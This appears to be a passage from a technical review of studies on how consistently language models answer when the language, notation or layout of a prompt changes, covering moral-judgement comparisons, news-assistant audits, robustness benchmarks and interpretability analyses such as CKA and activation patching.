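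*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the moral judgements of 13 open models with those of people. One dataset has judgements from native speakers of each of six languages. The models matched English speakers best, with a score of 0.75 out of 1. They scored 0.63 for Spanish speakers, 0.62 for Chinese speakers and 0.57 for Russian speakers, but only 0.47 for Arabic speakers and 0.32 for Hindi speakers. If models adopted the morals of the people whose language they were using, they should have matched speakers of the other languages more closely.

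The Hindi score is hard to interpret, though. If the two possible judgements are equally common, a model that always gives the same one scores about 0.33 on this measure. The models may have had trouble with the task in Hindi, in which case the score is weak evidence of whose morals they follow.

A shared task at CLEF 2025, a European conference on evaluating language software, covered a wider range of questions in less depth. *Overview and Joint Report of the Robustness and Consistency Task* (Karlgren, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 questions on relationships, values and customs, which volunteers and organisers translated by hand. Four teams submitted 35 sets of answers from seven models.

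The answers on values were very similar. Asked whether honesty or politeness matters more, the models chose honesty in three of the 35 sets and declined to choose in the other 32. Answers about customs varied more with the language. For example, breakfasts in the Finnish answers included *viili*, a fermented milk, and those in the Spanish answers included beans.

One team asked GPT-4.1 the questions in nine other English styles, such as polite, aggressive and jargon-heavy. GPT-4.1 then rated how closely each answer matched its answer to the original wording. The average ratings were between 3.1 and 3.7 out of 5. The team does not report repeating the original prompt, and two answers to the same wording might have scored no higher.

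### Audits of assistants in use

People usually use these models through products that also search the web and may take the user's location into account. Audits of such products mostly use questions about news, many of which have right answers. The largest is the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), for which 22 public broadcasters put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of 2,709 replies, most often with the sources.

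The problems occurred in every language, but the audit is weak evidence about whether language changed the answers. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own material where possible, and its own journalists marked the replies. A difference between the German and Georgian results could therefore come from the articles available or from stricter marking.

In *Talking points* (2025), Maristany de las Casas of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, reports a more tightly controlled audit. Researchers asked four chatbots 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. They used new accounts and, for languages other than English, connected through a country where the language is spoken. About 18% of the replies cited sources linked to the Russian state. These sources appeared in 12 of 60 replies in both Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 in both French and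 German, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The slant of the question mattered more, with 11% of replies to neutral questions citing such sources, compared with 24% of replies to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view.

An audit by Policy Genome found a much larger difference by language. It put the same seven questions to chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian (Samokhodskyi, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*). In an article for the Kyiv Independent, the auditor reports that Alice, an assistant from the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda on six of the seven questions (86%) in Russian and refused to answer six of the seven in English. The article calls this a deliberate weapon, but the audit's statement of method says that it does not aim to prove intent.

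The Social Science Research Council quotes another audit, by the news-rating company NewsGuard, in which chatbots failed on 55% of questions in Russian, 43% in English and 34% in French. NewsGuard blames the chatbots' reliance on poorer sources and state-controlled narratives in Russian and Chinese. If this is right, the same model could give different answers because its searches return different pages in each language. To check, auditors would have to run the questions with web search on and off, and repeat each one several times. An audit without these checks is still valuable, but it shows only what users received on certain days, not why.

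### No settled view, or a view for each audience?

A model whose opinion changes with the language may have no settled opinion, or it may be adapting to the people it expects to read the answer. The two explanations predict different results:

| Test | If the model has no settled view | If it adapts to its audience |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reword the question in one language | Answers vary about as much as between languages | Answers stay the same |
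| Compare the answers with speakers' own opinions | No particular match | Answers move towards those opinions |
| Name the same audience in every version | Differences remain | Differences shrink or disappear |

The results on the first test are mixed. In the experiment by Amayuelas and colleagues, changing the language had a larger effect than swapping synonyms. The pattern was not random, since the average of ten models predicted the eleventh model's neutral points across languages and topics with a correlation of 0.61. But all the models received the same translations, so quirks in them could have produced a shared pattern.

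The second test gives little support to adaptation. French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss often vote differently. Barmettler found no sign that the models' votes followed that divide, but 48 referenda are too few to rule out a moderate link. Amayuelas and colleagues found no match with cultural values beyond chance. The results from Farid and colleagues also give little support to adaptation, though the Hindi score is in doubt.

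Li and colleagues told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards. This reduced the effect of language but did not remove it, so adaptation to the moral standards associated with each language may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

A third explanation fits much of this evidence better. A model may have learned different associations from the text in each language, and so lean one way in Thai and another in English. Its answers would then be stable within each language but would not match the opinions of the people who speak it. The Finnish breakfasts look like real adaptation, and in that case the right answer also depends on the place.

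Medical professionals disagreed about whether developers *should* aim for the same answer everywhere. Bui and colleagues found no study that tests whether consistent or adapted medical answers lead to better outcomes for users. When they asked language models to stand in for the professionals they surveyed, the models overestimated how many doctors and language-technology researchers wanted consistency. Developers therefore cannot settle the question by asking their own models what users would prefer.

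Developers can aim to treat two sides evenly without aiming for the same answer in every language. Anthropic has published a procedure for checking whether a model helps equally with requests for and against a position. When Amayuelas and colleagues applied it, the judge model marked 14.5% of the pairs as uneven, with the most problems on gender, immigration and climate change. A model could pass this check in every language and still have a different neutral point in each. Among the 11 models, however, those whose neutral points depended less on language tended to be more even-handed (correlation −0.65, 95% interval −0.90 to −0.08).

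## Tests that vary several kinds of form together

A Danish hospital record may differ from an English exam question in language, notation and layout at once. A test with four languages, three notations and three layouts has 36 combinations. A tester who starts from the canonical form and changes one thing at a time covers only eight of them: the canonical form, three other languages, two other notations and two other layouts. The tester misses the other 28, in which two or all three things change together.

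### What only a crossed design can show

Suppose a model gets 95% of questions right in English prose, 90% in Danish prose and 93% in English JSON. How well should it do in Danish JSON? In percentage points, Danish costs 5 and JSON costs 2, so one might guess 88%. Percentages run out at 100, however, so statisticians usually add effects on the log-odds scale, as Enevoldsen and colleagues did for Multilingual GSM-Symbolic. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. The odds of a right answer are 19 to 1 in English prose, 9 to 1 in Danish prose and about 13.3 to 1 in English JSON, so the expected odds in Danish JSON are

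9 × 13.3 / 19 ≈ 6.3

or about 86%. If the model actually scores 75%, the missing 11 points are an *interaction*, a joint effect that differs from the sum of the separate ones. Perhaps the English field names lead the model to answer in English, and the software expects Danish. No single-axis test could reveal this, because none of them includes Danish JSON.

A small interaction is harder to interpret because even its direction can depend on the scale. A score of 87%, for example, would be slightly below the guess based on percentage points and slightly above the one based on odds. Measuring an interaction also takes roughly twice as many questions as measuring a difference between two forms with the same precision, because the estimate combines four scores instead of two.

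A tester who cannot run all 36 combinations can choose 12 that include every pairing of a language with a notation, a language with a layout, and a notation with a layout. Those 12 are enough to reveal a bad combination, but not always to identify the pairing responsible. *TESTNAV* (2026) instead searches for damaging combinations within a fixed budget. According to the paper, older tools, including CheckList, test each kind of change largely in isolation.

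Some combinations barely exist. Python's keywords are English words everywhere, so a "French" Python program can differ from an English one only in its comments, names and text strings. The formula P → Q has no language at all. (This is why the six forms in TriForm are not a full crossing of languages and notations.)

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic written in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with numerals, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. Language had a large effect on arithmetic in words, but the test could not show whether numerals reduce that effect, because 17 + 25 is the same string in all three languages. A tester would have to put the numerals inside Spanish and Italian sentences to find out.

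### Early comparisons and small crossed experiments

Ohmer and colleagues tested both translation and paraphrase on a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023. They compared its answers to English questions with its answers to English paraphrases and to German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish translations. No question was both translated and paraphrased. They also asked each English question twice in identical words to measure sampling noise.

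One set of questions asked who won medals in the women's downhill at various Winter Olympics. The model's answers were quite inconsistent even within English. Two runs of the same question agreed 88.9% of the time, but the original and its paraphrase agreed only 61.5% of the time. When asked who won bronze in 1988, the model named Brigitte Oertli for one wording and Karin Dedler for the other.

A follow-up experiment varied the language of the instruction and the language of the material, separately and together. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answers matched the English ones 57.9% of the time with only the instruction in German, 88.5% with only the sentences in German, and 51.2% with both in German. Since 57.9% of 88.5% is 51.2%, the two changes seem to have disturbed the answers more or less independently. Paraphrasing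 the instruction in English reduced agreement to 64.0%, while translating it into Swedish reduced it only to 82.4%, so translation doesn't always change more answers than paraphrase. Because the study tested only one model, it can't show whether models that are stable under translation are also stable under paraphrase.

Other experiments have found that the effects of different kinds of form depend strongly on each other. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) prompted five models in English or Norwegian, requested answers in either language, and counted the words in the answers.

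| Request | Answer | Length compared with all-English |
|---|---|---|
| English | Norwegian | 224 words shorter |
| Norwegian | English | 160 words shorter |
| Norwegian | Norwegian | 83 words shorter |

Norwegian answers were shorter than English ones after an English request but longer after a Norwegian one. If the effects of request language and answer language simply added, the Norwegian answers to Norwegian requests would have been 384 words shorter. Norwegian joins many compounds into single words, which lowers its word counts, but that can't explain why the difference reversed with the language of the request. The models seem to write less when they have to switch languages.

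It is hard to predict how the effects of different changes will combine. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) rewrote prompts to imitate people who learned English as a second language, added typos, and then did both. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, the combined drop in performance was smaller than the sum of the separate drops. This could be partly because typos cannot cause a model to miss a question that it already misses because of the rewriting. On the maths benchmark GSM8K, the combined drop roughly equalled the sum. But Romanou and colleagues found pairs of alterations that lowered Qwen3 8B's performance far more than either one alone.

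All these experiments combine changes within one kind of form, or within English. They are good evidence that the effects of separate changes can poorly predict their combined effect, but they do not measure the effect of changing the language together with the notation or layout.

### Languages and formats side by side

Companies that build software on language models face most of these changes in daily use. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on four office tasks, such as summarising a support case and answering a question from reference documents. They drew the material from 420 invented computer problems, changed one thing at a time, and compared each new reply with the original.

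Their score needs some care. A judge model, GPT-4.1, first decides whether the content of the reply has changed. If it has, the quality of both replies is compared, and any difference counts, including an improvement. Then

score = 1 − (share of replies with changed content) × (share of those with changed quality)

If 50 of 100 replies change in content, and 15 of those 50 also change in quality, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3, or 85%.

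| Change | Average of 11 models | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the same prompt twice) | 94.3 | 93.3 | 92.8 |
| Spelling, spacing, tone and similar edits | 85.5 | 90.7 | 76.2 |
| Format of the answer | 84.0 | 91.3 | 74.5 |
| Material in one language, reply in another | 82.1 | 90.6 | 53.4 |
| Everything in another language | 79.2 | 89.1 | 57.0 |
| Order of the parts of the prompt | 76.3 | 91.2 | 63.3 |

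The paper's summary mentions performance losses of up to 40 points. That figure refers to Llama's fall from 92.8 to 53.4 on this score, which does not measure accuracy, so some of the changed replies may have been better than the originals.

Bogavelli and colleagues crossed only the language of the material with the language of the reply, and report averages over the pairs. They list the lack of other combinations as a limitation, giving the example of a misspelled, unusually formatted query in a language other than English.

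Their results suggest that stability on one axis predicts stability on another. Across the 11 models, the averages for a change of language and a change of answer format have a correlation of about 0.90, and leaving out Llama, the weakest model, barely changes it. A developer could therefore have estimated a model's average score across formats fairly well from its performance in French and Japanese alone.

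The guess would have failed for particular formats. Ministral 3 8B, which came third overall, scored 96 with Markdown and 58 with YAML. Mistral Small scored 35 with XML and between 82 and 87 with the other four formats. Bogavelli and colleagues conclude that overall performance cannot predict how a model handles formats, which is right about single formats but too strong about averages. The reported averages may be somewhat too high. Mistral Small's five format scores have a mean of about 75, but its reported format score is 85. If the reported averages give too little weight to failures, the true correlation could be lower than 0.90.

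### How a small drop can go with very low consistency

InvariantBench, from Wasi and colleagues, covers a broader range of changes. It presents each of its 1,200 problems in four forms, drawn from 12 kinds of change, and tests 15 models. Four forms could test every combination of at most two kinds of change on a single problem, and the main results do not separate the effects of combined changes from those of individual ones. They also do not show whether a model that is stable under one kind of change is stable under the others.

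Strong models lost 1 to 5 points of accuracy when the form changed, and smaller ones lost more than 10. But most models had a full-consistency rate below 5%. The rate was above 48% for the best systems and above 98% for people.

These figures can be compatible, even though they look contradictory. Suppose a model fails each problem in exactly one of the four forms, with the failures spread evenly across the forms. Its accuracy is 75% in each form, so changing the form doesn't change its average accuracy, but its full-consistency rate is zero.

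A model that solves no problem in all four forms can average at most 75% accuracy. If it solves 5% of problems in every form, its average accuracy can be at most about 76% (or 81% if the original problem counts as a fifth form). If errors were independent and equally common in each form, a rate of 5% would correspond to an accuracy of about 47%, and a rate of 48% to about 83%. Most of the models must therefore have made many mistakes. Wasi and colleagues say that high accuracy overstates reasoning ability, but the models with rates below 5% cannot have had very high accuracy. The small drops in accuracy and the very low rates probably also describe largely different models, since the strong models had the small drops.

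The human result shows that the problems are easy for people, which makes the models' errors more puzzling. The problems may have been hard for the models, or strict marking may have rejected some correct answers. Reporting accuracy in each form and running the original four times would show how much of the inconsistency comes from the change of form.

A low rate can also come mostly from one kind of rewording. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Gu and Chen tested groups of five logically equivalent English questions. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the basic questions correctly but was consistent on only 60.3% of the groups. Independent errors at 98.9% accuracy would leave about 95% of groups consistent, so compounding explains very little of the inconsistency. The failures clustered on rewordings with extra negations, such as asking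 whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals. Such a sentence has the same truth conditions as the plain one but is harder to understand. The reasoning model o4-mini was consistent on 96.9% of the groups.

### Four axes within one language

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) also describe their changes as axes. Their tool, BenchDrift, rewrites English benchmark problems along four axes, which they call linguistic, referential, pragmatic and structural. These names do not match the usual ones. "Linguistic" here means wording, whereas in most of the studies above it would mean a change of language. The referential axis replaces names, and the pragmatic axis adds a setting, such as a farmer's market.

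The table lists some of the changes and the share of correct answers that each one made incorrect, pooled over eight open models and three benchmarks.

| Change | BenchDrift's axis | What it mainly alters | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the problem into smaller questions | Structural | Wording and organisation | 48.9% |
| Programming form | Structural | Notation | 41.2% |
| Narrative style | Linguistic | Wording | 27.9% |
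| Symbolic representation | Linguistic | Notation | 25.3% |
| Extra spaces | Structural | Layout | 11.7% |

These names could lead a reader to conclude wrongly that the table shows layout doing more damage than language. The only change to layout alone did the least damage, and none of the problems changed the language.

BenchDrift applies one change to each version of a problem, so it tests each axis separately. Thakur and colleagues found that the most harmful changes were largely the same across models, with an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. This shows that some changes are harder than others, but not that a model which handles one change well will also handle another well.

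The headline result is the gap between the share of problems a model solves in at least one wording and the share it solves in all of them. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of GSM8K problems in their original wording, 99.2% in at least one wording and 38.2% in all of them. Much of this gap comes from the number of attempts. A model with an independent 93.4% chance of solving each of 14 versions, the original and 13 rewordings, would solve all of them 38% of the time. The match is partly luck, because problems differ in difficulty and some changes do much more harm than others, but a gap this wide is not by itself evidence that wording matters. The rates for individual changes are better evidence, and repeated runs would make them stronger. Thakur and colleagues did not repeat runs because they assumed that a temperature of zero removes sampling noise.

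The most harmful change may also have altered the content. In one example, the original problem states that the third of four books is 5 mm thinner than the second. The reworded version has a question about how much thinner it is. Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, which was correct if the question replaced the fact. A language model checked that the rewordings kept the same answer, with no human review. When Thakur and colleagues used a different model to check the rewordings and mark the replies, the average share of problems whose answers went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to 36.2%.

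### Does stability carry over?

*Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026), a study of 11 models, uses "axis" in another sense, to mean a way of measuring the model's behaviour rather than a kind of form. Its axes are changes in the model's internal activity, in its reply and in its confidence, and how far the reply imitates the style of the prompt. The prompts are all in English and vary in politeness, in noise such as odd spacing, or in organisation. The researchers combined some features within each of these kinds of variation, such as the strength and position of the noise, but did not combine the kinds with each other.

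They found that a model can be stable by one measure and unstable by another. Of the eight open models, Qwen3.5 9B had the replies that changed the least, but its confidence changed the most. A model could also be stable under one way of comparing replies and unstable under another. For the three commercial models, the table gives the average change on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Change in words | Change in meaning |
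|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.51 | 0.12 |

Gemini's replies changed least in wording, and GPT-5.4's changed least in meaning, which matters more for most users. Some of the change in wording may also be sampling noise, since the score compares each new reply with a single original reply and has no baseline from repeating the same prompt.

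Omar and colleagues pooled the three families in these scores, so the results do not show whether a model that ignores odd spacing will also ignore a change in organisation. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) comes closer to answering this. The study altered 100 school maths problems in seven ways, each at up to five levels of severity, and recorded the level at which a model fell below 80% of its own original accuracy. GPT-4o mini fell below that threshold when the problems contained extra context, which Gemini 2.5 Flash handled without trouble. All four models fell below it when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, though that is more than a change of form. This study also tested the different kinds of alteration side by side.

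Tests of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search engines, have also given mixed results, and the choice of test data can alter which kind of change looks most disruptive. In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026), translating data originally in English disrupted eight of 11 models more than changing its length or wording did. When the data were multilingual, changes in length were the most disruptive for six of nine models.

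Together with the correlation of 0.90 in the office tasks, these results suggest that some models are generally steadier than others when results are averaged across many kinds of form. A model with a good average can still fail severely in one format or on one kind of prompt.

### A 24-fold fall in variation between languages

Peng (2026), in *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer*, varied both the language of prompts and the way they were organised. The study gave 60 tasks, such as writing a travel guide to Tokyo, to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Chinese, English and Japanese. Each task came in six versions. The simplest was a single sentence. Others spelled out details such as the purpose, audience and tone, under headings from a popular template like CO-STAR. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rated how well each reply met the user's likely aim, from 1 to 5.

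The standard deviation of the scores was 0.470 with one-sentence prompts and about 24 times smaller, 0.020, with CO-STAR prompts. Peng concludes that structure makes a model's performance nearly independent of language. If so, changing the layout would remove most of the effect of language, which would be a large and useful interaction.

However, the figure of 0.470 includes differences between models as well as between languages, because it is the standard deviation of nine averages, one for each model in each language. For one-sentence prompts, the standard deviation across languages within a single model was 0.18 for Claude, 0.28 for GPT-4o and 0.43 for Gemini. These also fell almost to zero with CO-STAR, so the effect remains when the models are considered separately.

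The bigger problem is that scores with CO-STAR were close to the maximum, averaging 4.978 out of 5. Claude scored exactly 5 on every task in all three languages. With nearly every reply getting the top mark, scores had almost no room to differ between languages. If nine averages have a mean of 4.978 and none can exceed 5, their standard deviation cannot be more than 0.067, even if a single model in a single language accounts for all the lost marks. The rise in the average therefore guaranteed at least a sevenfold fall in the standard deviation, whatever happened to the effect of language. A harder scale might still have shown large differences between the Chinese and English replies.

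Peng acknowledges that the scale may be too coarse to distinguish the templates, but does not apply the same caution to the comparison between languages. The detailed prompts also contain more information than the single sentence, so the two do not belong to the same equivalence set. A user who states the audience and purpose may get a more suitable answer whatever the prompt's layout.

The versions that stayed below the ceiling are more informative. One gave a detailed specification as raw JSON, and another gave such a specification in ordinary language. Averaged over the three models, the scores were:

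| Prompt | Chinese | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 4.34 | 4.50 | 4.54 |
| Specification in JSON | 4.67 | 3.11 | 4.64 |
| Specification in ordinary language | 4.84 | 4.25 | 4.96 |
| CO-STAR | 4.98 | 4.98 | 4.97 |

Switching from ordinary language to JSON lowered scores by 0.17 points in Chinese, 0.32 in Japanese and 1.14 in English. All three models did worst in English with JSON. The effect of layout therefore depended on the language. JSON widened the differences between languages, which is evidence against the claim that structure removes the effect of language.

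The result is also odd because models seldom do worst in English. The English specifications may have been poorer than the others, which would be consistent with their low score in ordinary language too. One could check this by translating the Chinese specifications into English, converting them to JSON with the same program and rerunning the test. Without that check, the result is weak evidence that JSON is harder for models in English, though it is still a good reason to test languages and layouts together.

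### What the combinations have added, and what they cost

Tests that vary several kinds of form have so far added mostly comparisons to what studies of language alone can show. Bogavelli and colleagues found that, for the same models and tasks, a new answer format disturbed replies nearly as much as a new language did. They also found failures that translation alone would not have exposed, such as Ministral's with YAML. Testing the same models on one kind of change at a time would have produced both findings, so neither needed a crossed design.

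There is much less evidence on joint effects. Of these studies, only Peng's reports a score for each combination of language and layout, and its clearest interaction may come from faulty prompts. For language and notation, the most suggestive result is still Reddy and colleagues' finding that models calculate better with unfamiliar digits when the surrounding words are in a language that uses those digits. The interaction in the Danish example is therefore plausible, but nobody knows how common or how large such interactions tend to be.

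Combining changes also makes it harder to keep the content the same. If 2% of altered versions are faulty, an item with all 35 altered versions in a full grid has about a 51% chance of including at least one faulty version. There were errors even in much smaller sets, such as the changed connectives that Thomas and Thomas inspected. Linguists checked Bogavelli and colleagues' translated prompts, but nobody checked the translated case notes and chat transcripts that went with them.

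Some faults in test items appear only when changes of form are combined. Danish uses a decimal comma, so two and a half is written 2,5. Commas also separate the cells in a CSV table, so a careless conversion splits the number in two. A tester who checked the translation and the conversion program separately would miss the error, because the Danish prose and the English table are both correct. The model's lower score on the Danish table would then look exactly like an interaction between language and layout.

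A smaller grid keeps testing manageable. A Danish hospital, for example, could measure the joint effect of language and format with four versions of each question: English and Danish, each in prose and in the hospital's own record format. A person can check the Danish prose, a program can convert the prose in both languages to the record format, and the person can then read a sample of the Danish records.

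## Evidence from internal representations

The tests described so far all compare a model's answers. Researchers who download a model can also record the numbers it computes before it answers. If an English sentence and a Python function produce similar numbers at some stage, the model may be treating them as the same problem, which would help explain why its answers agree.

### How researchers look inside a model

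A model passes text through a stack of layers, often around 30. After each layer, every token has a *hidden state*, a list of a few thousand numbers that the next layer takes as input and adjusts. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state, so researchers often use that one to represent the whole text. They can treat hidden states as points in a high-dimensional space and measure how close two of them are.

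In *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), researchers measure the distance between a model's representations of every pair of texts, then calculate how strongly those distances correlate with each of several predicted patterns. For example, the texts might be the rain inference and a problem about the greatest common divisor, each written in English and in Python. The two rain texts should be close together if the model arranges texts by content, while the two English texts should be close together if it arranges them by form.

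*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares two forms directly. For each form, researchers make a table of how similar every item is to every other item, and then compare the two tables:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

For example, Kᵢⱼ could be the similarity of items i and j in English, and Lᵢⱼ their similarity in Chinese. CKA is 1 if the two similarity tables are proportional. The formula uses only similarities within each language, so CKA can be 1 even if the English and Chinese states point in completely different directions.

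*Probing* means training a simple classifier to read some property from the hidden states. If a probe trained on one language works in another, that is evidence that the model encodes the property similarly in both. For example, *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for problem difficulty transferred best between languages in the early-to-middle layers and less well towards the top layers. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it.

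*Activation patching* tests whether the model uses an internal representation. Researchers run the model on one text, replace part of its hidden state with values from another text, and see how the output changes. This gives better evidence about causes than the other three methods, provided the researchers compare the new output with a suitable baseline.

### A shared middle stage

By 2024 there was good evidence that text in different languages passes through a common stage in a language model's middle layers. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to arithmetic, code, images and sound. Its name comes from a theory that a hub in the human brain combines meaning from sight, sound and language.

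One study compared the hidden states of 5,260 English sentences with those of their Chinese translations. In all four models tested, translations had more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. The study also used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to a middle layer to show which token the model would pick if it stopped there. When Llama-3 read Chinese text, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word itself from about layer 17 to layer 31. Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, showed the reverse pattern with English text.

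The results for notation were similar but less complete. "5+3" was close to "five plus three", and closer to "two plus six" than to sums with other values. A sentence such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" was closer to its logical formula than to the same formula with the two names swapped, so shared words can't explain the match. With code, the logit lens often showed ordinary English. After a comma in a Python list, for instance, Llama-2's middle layers favoured "and". But Wu and colleagues could not find similar hidden states for whole functions and their English descriptions, because the correspondence was often too abstract and inexact.

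They also tested whether the model uses this stage. In one experiment, they used English number words to push the model's hidden state towards 2 when it was about to complete "4=1+" with 3. At the best strength, the model produced the smaller number followed by "+1" in over 90% of such trials, making the sum correct. English words such as "good" and "bad" also changed the mood of Spanish and Chinese text about as well as words in those languages did.

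Similarity scores can exaggerate how much a model's internal representations share across languages. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) found a similarity of about 0.8 between languages in the middle layers of two older models, LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M. All their prompts ended with a phrase like "The answer is:", and in LLaMA2 the last token was usually the colon. States at the colon were already similar in the early layers, before the model could have worked out much about the question. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared different facts across languages, such as the capital of Canada in one language and the capital of Spain in another. Between layers 12 and 28 of LLaMA2, states for the same fact were more similar than states for different facts, so the shared colon does not explain all of the similarity.

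CKA between two languages can be high even when each language is in a separate model. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that had each learned a single language separately. Across 36 language pairs, CKA in the last layer averaged 0.78 for matching sentences and 0.17 when the sentences were shuffled. The models share no layers in which a hub could form. Their representations are probably similar because the texts describe the same world, so high CKA within one multilingual model may have the same cause.

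### What TriForm found

Yuan and Su built TriForm to test whether the shared stage extends beyond natural languages. It covers 18 concepts from arithmetic, logic, relations, causation and space, such as modus ponens and mental rotation. Each concept has three instances with different numbers or names, and each instance appears in the six forms of the rain example, for a total of 324 texts. Yuan and Su recorded the hidden state of each text's last token at every layer of five models with up to 8 billion parameters. All five were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

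| Model | Concept signal (RSA) | Form signal (RSA) | CKA for language | CKA for notation | CKA for layout | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.6B) | 0.100 | 0.430 | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.726 | 0.030 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.126 | 0.501 | 0.812 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.044 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.150 | 0.485 | 0.844 | 0.817 | 0.792 | 0.052 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.200 | 0.529 | 0.867 | 0.833 | 0.823 | 0.043 |
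| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.165 | 0.525 | 0.835 | 0.819 | 0.817 | 0.018 |

The hidden states follow form much more closely than concept, but the raw figures overstate the difference. If a fraction q of all pairs match, the highest possible correlation in this kind of analysis is √(3q(1 − q)). About 5% of the pairs share a concept and 16% share a form, so the maximum is about 0.39 for concepts and 0.64 for forms. The concept signal reaches between a quarter and a half of its maximum, and the form signal reaches between two-thirds and four-fifths, or slightly more.

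A probe trained to recognise the 18 concepts in one form also recognised them in another form 33% to 60% of the time, compared with 5.6% by chance. This is good evidence that some information about the topic survives the change of form. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because a probe can succeed by detecting a clue such as the letters "gcd", which may occur in prose, code and formulas.

Yuan and Su also claim that invariance to language, notation and layout converges as models grow, but the spread between the three CKA scores doesn't shrink steadily. It rises from 0.030 to 0.052 over the first three models, and only Llama has a smaller spread than GPT-2 XL, the smallest model. They also test layout with only one form, labelled steps, which changes the notation too.

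The CKA scores may be too high. The formula includes each text's similarity to itself, which is large in every form regardless of content. With only 54 texts per form and thousands of dimensions, these self-similarities can produce a high score even for unrelated texts. A shuffled comparison, like the one for the monolingual models, would show how much of the 0.72 to 0.87 comes from content, but Yuan and Su do not report one.

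### Ten directions for concepts

Yuan and Su then looked for a small part of the hidden state that carries the concept without the form. They averaged the 18 hidden states for each concept so that differences between the forms would largely cancel out. They used principal component analysis to find the ten directions along which these 18 averages differ most. They call this ten-dimensional space the Format-Agnostic Reasoning Subspace.

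Within this subspace the concept signal rises to between 0.32 and 0.37, close to its maximum, and the form signal nearly disappears. This is partly by design, because the concept labels were used to choose the directions. The subspace was therefore also built from nine concepts and tested on the other nine. In the three models with detailed results, the concept signal in this test was between 0.28 and 0.33, against a maximum of about 0.53 for nine concepts. That is a larger share of the maximum than in the full hidden state, so the directions generalise to some extent.

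They also compared the subspaces of different models and found average correlations of 0.79 to 0.92, which they describe as a universal structure. However, two ten-dimensional spaces that separate the same 18 concepts are bound to overlap. If each separated the concepts perfectly but was otherwise random, the average correlation would be about 0.7. The models agree more than this, but the lowest correlation is only about 0.09 above that baseline.

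To test whether the subspace affects the output, they patched it. If P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the ten directions, the new hidden state is

h_target + P(h_source − h_target)

For instance, the source could be the English version of the rain inference and the target the logical line. The researchers calculated what share of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same after the change.

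| Model | Ten concept directions | Printed 95% interval | Ten directions of greatest variation | Whole hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.904 | 0.82–0.89 | 0.645 | 0.474 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.922 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.595 | 0.436 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.943 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.632 | 0.478 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.955 | 0.91–0.94 | 0.740 | 0.557 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.641 | 0.465 |

The paper concludes that the subspace is sufficient for reasoning across forms because replacing it preserves 90% to 96% of the output. But replacing ten random directions preserves about 99%, so a high score mostly shows that the change was small. The source and target texts also express the same concept, so their hidden states probably differ little along directions that mainly separate one concept from another.

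Yuan and Su reply that the concept directions carry information, since removing them changed the models' predictions. They measured the change with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Removing the ten concept directions gave a divergence of 0.05 to 0.43, and removing five directions for form gave 0.70 to 2.02. In every model except GPT-2 XL, the form directions had at least 14 times the effect of the concept directions.

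A more convincing experiment would patch in a *different* concept and check whether the output changes to match. If the model is working on the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, and the researchers insert the directions from a problem whose answer is 4, the model should answer 4 instead of 6. TriForm's current texts can't be used for this because each one already includes its conclusion, so the next token is usually just the start of the next line and reveals little about the reasoning.

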